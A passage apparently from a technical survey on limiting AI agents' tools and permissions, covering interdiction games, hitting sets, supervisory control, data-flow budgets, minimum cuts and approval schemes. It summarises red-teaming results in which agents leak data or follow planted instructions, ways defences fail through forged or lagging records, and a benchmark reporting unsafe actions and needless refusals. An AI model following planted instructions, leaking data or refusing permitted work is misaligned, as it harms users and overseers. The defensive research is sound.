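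Most of the problems could not be solved with an exact planner in every round. Stopping the planner early made most of them solvable, and the heuristic planner was up to a hundred times faster still, so all but one took between 10 and 100 seconds. Finding the best restrictions was many orders of magnitude faster than using an exact planner to find the attacker's best plan in the unrestricted system, even though the defender's problem contains the attacker's. This is because the restrictions chosen in the first round already make the planning problem much smaller.

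They also tested a greedy method. It computes the attacker's best plan and, for each goal the plan achieves, finds the set of actions whose removal would block that goal and burden the defender least. It then makes the removal that helps the defender most, after allowing for the attacker's new plan, and repeats until no removal's benefit outweighs its burden. The results were close to optimal. The method was about ten times faster than the exact method on the smaller problems but slower on many of the larger ones, where it needed only about a tenth of the memory.

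The close match is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. In the earlier example, the agent's three plans do harm of 5, 50 and 0. Blocking only the first plan increases the harm, so the greedy method stops without blocking anything, even though blocking the first two together would eliminate the harm. This failure can occur only when the attacker and defender rank the outcomes differently, and in these experiments they differed only in the costs they counted.

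Some restrictions work only in combination, so a method that tries them one at a time could easily reject them. In Vorobeychik and Pritchard's simulated company networks, an attacker tried to reach one confidential file using known software flaws, stolen passwords and flaws not yet made public. One policy stopped the gateway machines from opening connections outside their own part of the network, and another stopped the servers from opening connections to any other machine. Neither policy made the network appreciably safer on its own, but together they reduced the probability of a successful attack by 0.15 on average.

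The main experiment in the same study asked which software flaws to patch first. The simulated machines had 104 known flaws in total, 81 of them from the standard Windows desktop. At each step the defender patched the flaw that reduced the risk most, aiming for at most a 5% chance of a successful attack. Patching fewer than ten flaws greatly reduced the risk. Greedy choice worked well here because a few easily exploited flaws appeared on many machines. Vorobeychik and Pritchard did not compute the optimum, so a shorter list may exist.

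### When the agent's steps can fail

Choosing restrictions is much harder when actions have uncertain outcomes. In Letchford and Vorobeychik's version with Markov decision processes, the program has to represent every state explicitly. It ran only on examples with 13 to 16 actions, and at 16 it needed about twenty times as much memory as the version without chance.

Panda and Vorobeychik, in *Scalable Initial State Interdiction for Factored MDPs*, avoid solving the attacker's problem again in every round. Their defender changes only the facts that are true at the start, not the list of actions. Removing a tool counts as such a change, as in Stackelberg planning. An optimal policy covers every state, including every starting state the defender could choose. The defender can therefore solve the attacker's problem once, look up the value of each possible starting state, and choose the one with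 the lowest sum of the attacker's value and the cost of the changes.

With 60 yes-or-no facts, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible starting states, too many to check one by one. Panda and Vorobeychik approximate the value of a starting state with either a weighted sum of simple functions or a neural network, then use the approximation to search for the best one. They tested four variants on planning benchmarks with 10 to 60 facts, which involved keeping a computer network running, choosing university courses and containing a wildfire. All four gave the defender similar results, far better than making random changes or none, and the variants that learned the value by trial and error scaled best.

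Similar results from four approximations don't show that any of them is near the optimum. A search for the starting state with the lowest *estimated* value also tends to pick states whose value the approximation underestimates, where the attacker can do better than the defender expects. The method is useful for proposing restrictions in large, uncertain problems, but a separate planner should check the result before anyone relies on it.

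### Blocking access in company networks

The largest experiments concern Active Directory, Microsoft's standard system for managing accounts and access in Windows networks. Each vertex of the graph is a computer, an account or a group of accounts, and each edge is an existing permission or known exploit that leads from one to another. The attacker's goal is the Domain Admin account, which controls the whole network. Attackers can use the program BloodHound to compute the shortest path to it. The defender blocks an edge by revoking the access or monitoring it.

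This closely parallels a company revoking an agent's permissions, except that the defender can block each edge separately. The defender also has a fixed budget, usually too small to block everything, so the task is to minimize the attacker's chance of success.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, generated a network with 2,000 computers, which gave 5,997 vertices and 18,795 edges. The attacker starts at a random one of several entry points, takes the shortest open path, and has a 5% chance of failure at each step. With five entry points and ten edges to block, they compared three methods over ten trials:

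| Method | Attacker's average chance of success | Time per trial | Trials with an optimal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 0.308 | 5.5 seconds | 10 |
| Neural network | 0.324 | 34 seconds | 9 |
| Greedy choice | 0.483 | 0.1 seconds | 1 |

The greedy defence left the attacker with a chance of success more than half as large again as the optimum.

Greedy choice failed because the attacker could substitute one edge for another. In a small example from the paper, three entry points all lead to one computer, and two edges lead from that computer towards the Domain Admin. Blocking only one of these two edges achieves nothing because the attacker uses the other, so greedy choice never blocks either. With a budget of two, it blocks two entry points and leaves the third open, although blocking both onward edges would stop every attack.

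The same problem arises with the office agent's send_mail and post_web. A defender who measures each removal by how much it reduces the harm sees no benefit in removing send_mail while post_web still works. Greedy choice on a list of supports is less prone to this problem because it counts how many strategies each removal blocks, so removing send_mail gets some credit even while post_web remains.

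How much this matters depends on the network. Removing four vertices from the simulated network eliminated its cycles, and greedy choice was then optimal in all ten trials. When Guo and colleagues added substitute routes to the cycle-free network, greedy choice failed in four of ten trials. When they doubled the budget and the number of entry points on the original network, greedy choice did slightly better than the neural network because it had spare blocks to use on the substitutes. When they also doubled the number of blockable edges, the neural network did better again, scoring 0.226 against 0.287 for greedy choice (lower is better).

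A second study, *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022), lets the attacker choose the best entry point and gives edges different failure rates. Success rates multiply along a path, so taking logarithms turns the attacker's problem into an ordinary shortest-path problem. The defender's problem remains NP-hard even if all attack paths are short, but these networks follow the organisation chart, so they look almost like trees, and most vertices have only one way onward. A stretch without branches needs at most one block, so the algorithm can treat it as a single unit and pass a much smaller problem to an integer programming solver. The method worked on networks with tens of thousands of vertices.

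All the networks in both studies were synthetic, because companies treat their real graphs as confidential. The algorithms depend on the graphs being tree-like, so a defender using them for an AI agent has to know whether the agent's tools form a similar graph.

### AI systems as strategy finders

Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, built a graph of 914 tools from 30 simulated services, including mail, calendars, payments and a smart home. A Claude model read each tool's description and listed its preconditions, its effects and the harm it could contribute to. An edge leads from one tool to another if an effect of the first can satisfy a precondition of the second. The graph has 29,367 edges, about 32 per tool, compared with about three per vertex in the simulated Active Directory network. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since a tool may have preconditions besides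 the one an edge satisfies, but a graph this dense is far from a tree. Substitutes are probably common in it, so greedy choice may do badly and the tree-based shortcuts may not help.

X-AgentRed uses the graph to look for harmful strategies in four stages:

1. It picks a harm and a tool that could cause it, then walks backwards along random edges to build a path of up to 12 tools.
2. It writes a scenario around the path, with a harmless request from the user and an environment in which carrying out the request could cause the harm.
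3. It runs the target agent on the scenario. Two other AI models judge the result, and both must agree that harm occurred.
4. If the scenario caused harm, it swaps some of the less important tools for neighbours in the graph. If a step failed, it adds the missing preconditions and rebuilds the path that leads to that step.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to sort out a customer's disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. The chat channel turns out to be shared with an outside collections company. The agent gathers the customer's address, purchases, refunds and support tickets from several services and posts them in the channel, and each call looks like ordinary office work.

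Jung and colleagues ran 250 scenarios against each of four agents, and 192 of the 1,000 scenarios ended in harm. The rate ranged from 7.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 31.6% for GLM-5.2. Two earlier methods, which use a language model to propose combinations of tools, produced 105 and 27 harmful scenarios according to the same judges.

Before using these paths in a hitting set problem, a defender should shrink each one to its support by removing tools one at a time and rerunning the scenario to see whether the harm still occurs. Half of the successful paths had at least eight or nine steps, and many of those steps may have nothing to do with the harm. If the defender treats the whole path in the billing example as a support, the algorithm may remove the price lookup tool, which would not stop the leak. The next search would then find the same leak by a slightly different path.

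A search that finds no harmful strategies may have missed some. When X-AgentRed reworked some of the paths that had failed to cause harm, 15.5% of the reworked scenarios caused harm. The average target agent used only 41.5% of the tools across all 250 scenarios combined, so most tools went untested. The result also depends on what counts as harm. Counting a scenario as harmful when either judge flagged it, instead of requiring both, would have raised the harm rates by 15 to 30 percentage points.

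Suppose each attempt finds an open strategy with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. After 250 failures, the defender can be 95% confident that p is below about 1.2%. That may still be too high, because if p is 1%, an attacker who searches the same way has a 95% chance of finding an open strategy within 300 attempts. The calculation also covers only strategies that the search can generate. Even a very long search might never find a strategy that needs a connection missing from the graph or more than 12 steps.

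When a complete planner finds no harmful strategy, none exists in its model, but the model may leave out something the real agent can do. Red-teaming can expose such omissions because it runs the actual agent, though it can miss harmful strategies. It therefore makes sense to use red-teaming to find strategies and correct the model, and a complete planner to check the final set of restrictions.

None of these experiments used interdiction to choose an AI agent's tools. Jung and colleagues search for harmful strategies but don't choose what to remove. *PRISM* comes closer, since its defender anticipates an attacker's reply when granting tools, but that attacker only follows connections through a graph and doesn't plan. The obvious next experiment would use a system like X-AgentRed as the strategy finder in constraint generation, removing tools after each round and searching again. The searches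 would take most of the computation. X-AgentRed needs about 22 model calls to generate each scenario, so a round of 250 scenarios takes some 5,500 calls before the target agent runs.

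## What restrictions cost in useful work, and narrower alternatives

The blocking set with the fewest removals is not always the cheapest. Suppose the company has estimated how many hours of work it would lose each week without each tool:

| Tool | Lost work |
|---|---|
| read_mail | 10 |
| fetch_web | 8 |
| read_files | 7 |
| send_mail | 5 |
| run_code | 4 |
| pay_invoice | 2 |
| post_web | 1 |

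Adding these figures gives a cost for each of the six minimal blocking sets:

| Removed tools | Cost |
|---|---|
| send_mail, post_web, run_code, pay_invoice | 12 |
| read_files, run_code, pay_invoice | 13 |
| read_mail, fetch_web | 18 |
| fetch_web, send_mail, run_code, pay_invoice | 19 |
| read_mail, send_mail, post_web, run_code | 20 |
| read_mail, read_files, run_code | 21 |

The smallest set of restrictions removes only the two incoming channels, but it loses 18 units of useful work. The set that loses the least removes four tools and loses 12 units. It also protects against more, because the agent can still read but cannot send, publish or run anything, or make payments. This stops leaks that the agent starts for its own reasons, which removing the incoming channels does not.

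The earlier algorithms need only small changes to handle costs. The greedy algorithm now picks the tool that appears in the most open strategies per unit of cost, and here it finds the lowest-cost set. The linear program multiplies each tool's fraction by its cost. Its minimum total is also 12, which proves that no blocking set has a lower cost.

The company doesn't need to know precisely how much work it would lose from each restriction. The two sets of restrictions that lose the least work both remove run_code and pay_invoice, and differ only in how they stop the leaks. The first removes send_mail and post_web, which loses 6 hours a week, and the second removes read_files, which loses 7. If post_web is really worth 3 hours a week, the second set loses the least work, so the estimate for post_web is the one to check.

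### When costs do not add up

Adding up the useful work lost with each tool assumes that each loss is the same whatever else the company has removed. This fails when one tool can substitute for another. Suppose the office can tell customers about closures by mail or on its website. Removing only post_web does little harm because the mail still goes out, but removing both tools might mean a loss of 9 instead of the 6 found by adding their separate losses. The total loss for the four-tool set is then 15, compared with 13 for {read_files, run_code, pay_invoice}.

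When one tool depends on another, adding up the work lost by removing each one overstates the total loss. If all invoices arrive by mail, an agent without read_mail has no invoices to pay, so removing pay_invoice as well loses no more work. The sum of 12 is too high because it counts some of the lost work twice.

The company can list the agent's tasks and, for each task, the sets of tools that are enough to do it, rather than estimate the useful work lost for each of the 128 combinations of tools. Each set contains tools that are needed together, and a task has more than one set when some tools can replace others. The agent loses a task only if every set for that task includes a removed tool.

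### Blocking harm while keeping tasks possible

Let S₁, …, Sₘ be the supports of the harmful strategies, and let Wⱼ₁, Wⱼ₂, … be the sets of tools that can do required task j. The defender looks for a set of removals R such that

- R ∩ Sᵢ ≠ ∅ for every harmful strategy i, and
- for every required task j, R ∩ Wⱼₗ = ∅ for at least one l.

If several sets qualify, the defender can choose the one that loses the least valuable optional tasks.

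Suppose the office agent has to sort incoming mail, which takes read_mail, and look up suppliers, which takes fetch_web. Two of the six minimal blocking sets, with costs 12 and 13, allow both tasks. If the agent also has to acknowledge customers' messages, it needs send_mail, and only {read_files, run_code, pay_invoice} allows all three tasks. If it must also answer customers' questions from the company's documents, none of the sets works, because that task needs {read_mail, read_files, send_mail}, which is also the support of a leak.

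A suitable R exists exactly when the defender can pick one set of tools for each required task so that the picked sets together contain no complete support. If each task has only one possible set, the defender can check this easily by combining the sets, which gives the tools that least privilege would grant, and looking for a support among them. If tasks can have alternative sets, deciding whether a suitable R exists is NP-complete, because any 3-SAT formula can be translated into this problem. Each variable becomes two tools, "true" and "false", and a harmful strategy that uses both. Each clause becomes a task that any one of three tools can do.

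Tasks that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Sorting mail needs only read_mail, and paying the rent on a fixed date needs only pay_invoice. But an agent with both tools can pay a false invoice that arrives by email. Two agents that can't communicate could do both jobs safely.

Metabolic engineers have worked on the same problem for about two decades. A cell's metabolism is a network of chemical reactions, and engineers can stop a reaction by deleting the genes behind it. They want to stop the cell from making unwanted products without killing it. *Minimal cut sets in metabolic networks* (Klamt, Zanghellini and von Kamp, 2025) reviews the methods. The smallest groups of reactions that can keep running together correspond to supports, and the minimal cut sets are the minimal hitting sets of those groups.

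In the review's small example, eight minimal cut sets stop the cell from making one product. One of them blocks the cell's nutrient intake, which also stops everything else. If the cell must still be able to make a second product, only four of the eight qualify. Discarding unsuitable candidates during the search is often faster than filtering a finished list. For whole organisms, current methods use integer programming to find the smallest suitable sets directly, and some let users assign a separate penalty to each deletion.

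The method has worked in the laboratory. *Genome-scale metabolic rewiring improves titers rates and yields* describes a search for ways to make a bacterium produce the pigment indigoidine. The search required the cell to still be able to grow at 10% or 25% of its maximum yield, and it ruled out some deletions, much as a defender marks a tool as forbidden. According to Klamt and colleagues, the researchers chose one of 63 solutions, suppressed 14 reactions at once and reached about half of the theoretical maximum yield.

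One gene can serve several reactions, and in one study only 7% of the cut sets computed for reactions were feasible as gene deletions. For agents, counting settings instead of tools avoids the same mistake of choosing cuts that can't be made. Requiring only that a function stay *possible* is also a weak standard, because an agent may still have enough tools for a task but fail at it more often than before.

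### Finding out what a task needs

A metabolic engineer can start from a published map of the cell's reactions, but no such map exists for an agent's tasks, so the defender has to find out which tools each task needs. Logs of past calls are a poor guide because they also include tools that the agent used but could have done without.

*PRISM* measures by experiment how much a task needs a tool. It defines necessity as the probability of success with the tool minus the probability without it, given a fixed set of other tools. In the failed-release example, the agent could manage without its terminal, but removing the tool that reads cloud files cut the success rate from 93% to 5%, even though the terminal was still available. The cloud-file tool could therefore substitute for the terminal but not the reverse, which a single fixed penalty for removing each tool can't express.

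Testing every combination of tools is impossible, so the experimenters ran 512 trials on each of three benchmarks and trained a model to predict whether a task would succeed with a given set. They then grouped similar tasks into roles, each with its own tool list. Across 325 tasks and 160 tools, this reduced the average number of tools available from 45.7 to 9.9. The success rate was 78.2%, compared with 79.4% with full access.

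That is a very small loss, but an average doesn't show which tasks failed. A difference of 1.2 points is about four tasks in 325, and a company might care a lot about one of them. The predictions also became less reliable as the experimenters removed more tools. They were right 88.7% of the time with one or two tools missing, but 81.4% with only 20% to 40% of the tools left. The final tool lists are in this 20% to 40% range. The benchmarks are simulations that return less varied results than real services, so the estimates may be optimistic.

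The agent carried out a high-risk action in 6.1% of 486 cases with planted instructions, down from 58.2%. Most of the remaining failures were in tasks that needed a tool that changes things. In these tasks, as with the office agent's answers to customers, blocking whole tools can't prevent the harm without also preventing the task.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, work from written descriptions instead of trials. For each tool, a description lists the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk, and any authorisation that must come first. At every step, a planner looks for the path to the user's goal with the lowest value of

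Σ c + λ Σ r

where both sums run over the tools on the path. c is a tool's ordinary cost, which is 1 in the experiments, and r is 0, 1 or 4 for low, medium or high risk. λ sets how heavily risk counts. The agent sees only the next tool on the path, and a risky tool stays hidden until its authorisation is in place. For example, the tool that sends mail appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

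Iyer and Babu call this risk-aware causal gating and tested it on 182 tasks with a library of 100 tools. The number of risky tools visible at each step fell from 26 to an average of 0.18, and the test agent still completed every task. Planted instructions triggered risky calls in 25% of trials when the planner ignored risk and authorisation, and in none with the full method. These two rates were identical across seven language models because a quarter of the benchmark's stress tasks contain a risky shortcut, which the planner without those checks always takes. Iyer and Babu wrote the benchmark themselves and have not yet tried the method on attacks that others designed.

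A badly chosen λ can make tasks fail without improving safety. At λ = 0.5, a high-risk tool adds only 2 to a path's score, so the planner picks a short, risky path over a longer one that gets authorisation first. The gate then withholds the risky tool and the task stops. Half of the tasks that needed authorisation failed this way. At λ = 2, all of them succeeded, and no planted instruction got through at either setting.

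### Forbidding an action only in some states

The gate hides the mail tool at some moments and shows it at others. A conditional restriction like this can stop a harmful strategy while keeping all the tools in use. Control theory precisely describes the best restriction of this kind.

In the 1980s, the control theorists Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham studied systems that move from state to state through separate events, such as a machine starting or a part arriving. A supervisor is a program that follows these events and forbids some of them. It can forbid only controllable events. For an agent, tool calls are controllable, but the text of an incoming email is not. With a complete model of the system, the supervisor can be computed in three steps:

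1. Mark every state in which the harm has happened.
2. Mark every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a marked state, and repeat until there are no more to mark.
3. Forbid each controllable event that leads from an unmarked state to a marked one.

The second step matters when harm can follow without another tool call. If the office's server publishes everything in a shared folder at midnight, the supervisor has to stop the agent from copying a private file there, because it cannot stop the publication. (If certain tasks must also stay possible, the procedure marks the states from which the agent can no longer finish them, and then repeats.)

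For the office agent, the relevant facts are whether it has read outside content and whether it has read a private file:

| What the agent has read in this session | What the supervisor forbids |
|---|---|
| Nothing from outside | nothing |
| A web page | run_code |
| An email | run_code, pay_invoice |
| A private file and a web page | run_code, send_mail, post_web |
| A private file and an email | run_code, pay_invoice, send_mail, post_web |

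This blocks all six harmful strategies and the email leak through the website, which the list of six omits. Every tool remains usable in some state. For example, the agent can mail out a document at the user's request, as long as it hasn't read anything from outside first.

Ramadge and Wonham showed that this supervisor is maximally permissive, meaning that it allows everything that any other safe supervisor allows. This is because, if two supervisors are safe, so is one that allows every sequence of events that either of them allows. Blocking sets don't combine this way, since restoring every tool that either of two sets leaves in place may restore all seven. A defender who removes whole tools therefore needs to know what the tools are worth to choose among six minimal sets, while the best supervisor is the same whatever they are worth.

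However, the result assumes that the supervisor can observe every event that matters. Suppose it can't detect when the agent opens a file. It can forbid opening files or forbid sending mail, and either restriction is safe, but it can't forbid sending mail only after the agent has opened a file. There is no longer a single best answer, so the defender again has to weigh restricting one tool against restricting the other.

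Relying on the model to keep track of the state is not a good substitute. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri et al., 2026) tested 13 models in long interactions where a permitted action can become forbidden, for instance because an authorisation expires or the recipient changes. Across the models, the rate of unsafe actions ranged from 2% to 58%, and needless refusals from 7% to 33%. The model with the most unsafe actions also had the most needless refusals.

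### Permissions that shrink as data flows

The supervisor in the table still prevents the agent from using the company's documents to answer customers' questions. It treats all files alike, although mailing out the price list, unlike the salary list, is harmless. A finer restriction attaches permissions to the data.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, give each piece of data a budget, which is the set of places it may still go. When a tool t combines inputs x₁, …, xₖ into an output y, the output's budget is

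B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where Pass(t) is the most that the tool's own declaration allows. The result can go only where every input could have gone. Before a call sends data anywhere, a program between the agent and its tools checks that the destination is in the budgets of all the data behind the call. Each step can only shrink a budget, so no chain of summarising, merging and reformatting can give data a destination that its sources lacked. A signed token that works once can grant an exception.

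Suppose an agent may show the price list on the user's screen or send it by mail, but may only show the salary list on the screen. The agent can read a customer's question, look up the price and reply. It can't use the same three tools to leak the salary list, because it isn't allowed to mail that list. This rule handles the case where the task and the leak need exactly the same tools.

The checking program can't determine which parts of a model's input went into a given sentence, so it applies a single limit, based on everything the model has read, to everything the model writes. Once the agent has read the salary list, it can't mail out anything for the rest of the session, not even a price.

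Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones. Attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs without the defence and in at most 4.8% with it. The agents still completed 96% to 100% of the ordinary tasks. On a separate set of harder legitimate tasks, the defence wrongly blocked 45%, and starting each task with a fresh budget reduced this to 20%. Most of the attacks that still worked ran through scripts and command-line programs, where the checking program can't track data. For the office agent, budgets can therefore replace removing send_mail, but not removing run_code. The results also depend on correct declarations for every tool.

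*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a similar defence that grants permissions for one user request at a time. Under attack, agents with this defence scored within 4.18 percentage points of undefended agents on useful work, but the tests did not include attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Minimum cuts while the agent works

Two recent systems apply graph cuts to running agents. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes a minimum cut before every tool call. It records where each piece of data came from and draws a graph from untrusted or protected sources to the effect of the pending call. If the effect could be unsafe, it finds the minimum cut that separates the effect from those sources. Past calls can't be undone, so it can cut only the pending call's links, either by severing those to the suspect data or by blocking the whole call.

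A second check compares the effects of the call with what the user's request authorises. A third component can restore a blocked call that passes this second check. Li and colleagues measured the parts separately on a sample of cases from several benchmarks, two of which appear here:

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | AgentDojo: tasks done | AgentDyn: attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: tasks done |
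|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Minimum cut only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Authorisation check only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full system | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

On its own, the minimum cut stopped every attack in these two benchmarks, but it also stopped nearly all of the useful work. Each cut was the optimal way to separate the sources from the effect. However, a path in the graph shows only that outside data could have influenced a call, which is true of almost everything an agent does after reading its mail. In AgentDyn, the program proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 calls, and it never executed a milder change than blocking the call. The agent could do the work again only when the system restored calls that the user had authorised.

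Restoring a call reopens the paths that the cut closed, so the mathematical guarantee of separation no longer holds for that call. Li and colleagues define a stricter version that keeps the guarantee, but their experiments use the version that restores calls. On the full benchmarks, the version that restores calls lost at most three percentage points of useful work, much less than in the AgentDyn sample, which has a different mix of tasks.

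*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) uses a cut only after something has gone wrong. Its system runs many agents that exchange results, and it records which agent used which data. When an alert identifies a faulty result, the system traces everything derived from it. By default, it pauses all the affected agents. It can also compute a minimum-cost cut, choosing among switches that pause a task, hold back its output or revoke a single permission. Each switch's cost is an estimate of the healthy work it would stop. The system considers only switches that can take effect before the harmful action would happen.

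Label cut is a special case of this problem, since revoking one shared credential can affect many agents at once. But most switches act on a single agent and are nested: pausing a task stops everything that holding back its output would stop, and holding back its output stops everything that revoking one of its permissions would stop. If all the switches are single-agent and nested, one run of a fast maximum-flow algorithm finds the optimum. Each exception at most doubles the number of runs.

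Zhan and colleagues compared their system with the controls in A2A, Google's framework for connecting agents, in 42 runs with faulty content:

| Response to the alert | Runs with no harmful action afterwards | Median share of healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel all agents | 42 | 0% |
| Airlock: pause all affected agents | 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: minimum-cost cut | 42 | 100% |

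The cut's advantage over pausing was not statistically significant in matched runs, but it was large when faults spread quickly. In ten such runs, pausing kept 54% of the healthy work and the cut kept all of it. In a physical smart-home test with a corrupted calendar, both methods stopped all the wrong lamp commands after the alert. Pausing silenced the household's assistant. Under the cut, the assistant lost only its power to control devices and post announcements, and it answered five of six questions correctly.

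A narrow cut protects only what the defender has marked for protection. In another smart-home test, the designers had not marked replies to users, and the cut let through more than 30 answers per run that relied on the faulty data. The estimates of lost work were also poor. Their rank correlation with the computing work actually lost was only 0.13, where 1 would mean a perfect match in ranking. A different estimate, based on how much work each agent still had the budget to do, reached 0.7 in a later check. Bad estimates don't make a cut unsafe, but the cut with the lowest estimated loss may not be the one that loses the least work.

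### Asking a person

The defender can require a person's approval for an action instead of forbidding it. The office agent could then prepare payments for invoices that arrive by mail, and a person would approve or reject each one. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how much an agent relies on such approvals. One is the total number of approvals across the tasks the agent completes. The other is the share of tasks it completes with at most k approvals each, so k = 0 gives the share it can do alone.

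These measures change how much useful work strict rules seem to prevent. Earlier studies compared agents that followed strict rules, with no approvals allowed, to unrestricted agents that in practice would have needed permission for every important action. Kolluri and colleagues made both kinds of agent ask when necessary. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model, a basic agent that needed approval for every consequential action could do 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks on its own. FIDES, an existing agent that asks only when outside data might have influenced an action, could do 50.1%. Their own agent, Prudentia, could do 59.1%.

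FIDES and Prudentia hide untrusted text from the planning model. The model can pass a hidden email to another tool without reading it, but if it reads the email, its later actions may need the user's approval. Prudentia explains these rules in the model's instructions so that the model can avoid reading hidden text unnecessarily. Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

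The figures depend on people approving and refusing correctly. Kolluri and colleagues note that frequent requests tire users, who start approving without looking. Fewer requests should help, but each endorsement then matters more, because wrongly endorsing a planted email lets it steer everything that follows, while wrongly approving an action permits only that action.

### The price of narrower rules

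Unlike removing a tool, enforcing a conditional restriction requires an accurate record of what the agent has read and done, and that record can fail in several ways.

An attacker may be able to write to the record. When Iyer and Babu let planted text forge an authorisation, the success rate of attacks on their method rose from zero to 25%, the same as without the gate. The record may also be late. When Zhan and colleagues overloaded their system with 63 sites, its records fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only one of 22 runs avoided harmful actions after the alert. Some information flows may never enter the record. *PRISM* missed seven cases in which an agent passed on a credential in ordinary sentences instead of as a recognisable value.

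Clearing the record between tasks reduces needless blocking, but it is safe only if the agent carries no information from one task to the next. An agent that saves notes between sessions could write down a salary today and mail it tomorrow, unless the restrictions on the salary also apply to the notes.

Conditional rules therefore make sense only for tools useful enough to justify the extra effort. The office can remove post_web and lose an hour of work a week, which leaves one fewer exit to monitor. It can also remove run_code and lose four hours, because a program written by the agent can move data without the record tracking it. The office can then limit send_mail with budgets and have a person approve payments. The company keeps its incoming mail, web access and files, and the record has to be accurate for only one remaining exit.

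## When the agent does not choose as the model assumes

Whether a restriction is worth the useful work it prevents depends on what the agent does once the restriction is in place. The Stackelberg game predicts this by assuming that the agent has a stable goal, sees the restrictions, and picks the remaining strategy that best serves that goal.

A complete and enforced blocking set does not depend on these assumptions. They matter when a harmful strategy stays open and the defender expects the agent to avoid it because it has become harder to carry out or because another option looks better.

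One example is the proposal by Parkinson and colleagues to charge agents for extra privileges out of a limited budget. Earlier schemes charged employees in a similar way, and employees had a reason to save because spending too fast was likely to bring an audit. An agent doesn't fear audits and has no built-in reason to save. The budget therefore restrains it only if software outside the AI model stops granting privileges when the budget runs out, at which point the scheme is removing privileges rather than pricing them.

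### Quantal response

Quantal response is a model of choice in which an agent picks better options more often, but not always. In its usual form, the probability of option i is

P(i) = exp(λuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ)

where uᵢ is the value of option i to the agent, the sum runs over all the available options, and λ is the agent's sensitivity to value. At λ = 0 the agent picks at random. As λ grows, its choices approach best response.

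Suppose the office agent has to announce new prices. It can write a program that does the job but exposes private data, use post_web, or leave the job to a colleague. Only the program is harmful. The first two options are worth 2 to the agent and the third is worth 1. At λ = 1 the weights are e² ≈ 7.39, 7.39 and e ≈ 2.72, so the agent picks the harmful program 42% of the time. If the company removes post_web, that share rises to 73%.

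| Sensitivity λ | Harmful share with all three options | Harmful share without post_web |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 42% | 73% |
| 3 | 49% | 95% |

A pessimistic defender who assumes best response expects the agent to choose the harmful program with or without post_web, because that program ties for best in both cases. The defender therefore sees no danger in removing post_web. Removing run_code instead reduces the harmful share to zero at every sensitivity.

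The formula divides a removed option's share among the remaining options in proportion to their existing shares. Some of them may be closer substitutes for the removed option than the formula assumes. If every agent that would have used post_web wrote a program instead, the harmful share would be 84%.

The earlier proof that fewer options never help the agent also assumed perfect choice. An imprecise agent can benefit from losing an option it would only have picked by mistake. This is consistent with the few *PRISM* scenarios in which extra tools made an agent worse at its task. Removing a useless tool can therefore increase the harm, even when the agent's goal is exactly the harm the defender wants to prevent.

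Deterrence is also weaker against an imprecise attacker. In the earlier leak example, requiring approval for read_files raised the effort of the easiest leak to 8, so a stranger who valued the salary list at 7 gave up. Under quantal response at λ = 1, a stranger choosing among all four routes and doing nothing still tries to get the list 35% of the time. Nearly a third of these attempts use a route other than the easiest, so extra routes matter even if a perfect planner would never take them. The approval would have to add 9 units of effort instead of 5 to bring the stranger's overall chance of trying below 1%.

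### Interdiction against an imprecise attacker

*Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary* (Mai, Bose and colleagues, 2023) adds quantal response to a network game. The defender has a limited number of resources of different kinds and assigns them at random to critical nodes. In the office, the resources could be an accountant who can check some of the payments and an engineer who can check some of the programs. The attacker knows the probability xₛ that someone will check node s, but not which nodes will be checked on a given day.

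At each node, the attacker chooses the next one by quantal response. This turns out to be the same as choosing a whole path τ with probability

P(τ) = exp(U(τ)/μ) / Z

where U(τ) is the total value of the path to the attacker, Z is the sum of the same exponential over all paths, and μ plays the role of 1/λ. The defender maximises Σₛ r(s, xₛ)·P(the attacker visits s), where r is the defender's reward at a node given its cover.

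One difficulty is the number of paths, since a plan with twenty steps and two options at each has over a million. But the sum of their weights is a product of twenty two-term sums. The same idea works on any network without cycles, because the total weight of all paths onward from a node can be computed from the totals for the nodes that come directly after it. Solving a single system of linear equations gives all the totals, which also give the direction in which changing the cover helps most.

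Following that direction leads to a cover that no small change can improve, but it may still be far from the best one. Mai and colleagues therefore also solve a restricted version in which the attacker may cross only one critical node. If values change linearly with cover, any cover in this version that no small change can improve is the best one. It is also close to optimal for the full problem when paths through several critical nodes carry little weight. They prove that the full problem is NP-hard when the attacker is perfectly rational (μ = 0), but the proof doesn't establish whether planning against an imprecise attacker is any easier.

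The tests used random networks with 20 to 100 nodes. Solving the restricted version first and then improving the result gave the best cover. Following the gradient directly achieved between 94% and almost 100% of that cover's value, and a simple method that sampled 1,000 paths achieved 93% to 97%. These networks were dense and four-fifths of their nodes were critical, so typical paths cross several critical nodes, which makes the guarantee weak. The experiments also took μ as given. A company would have to estimate it from an attacker's past choices, and it may never have seen any.

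### Agents that do not react

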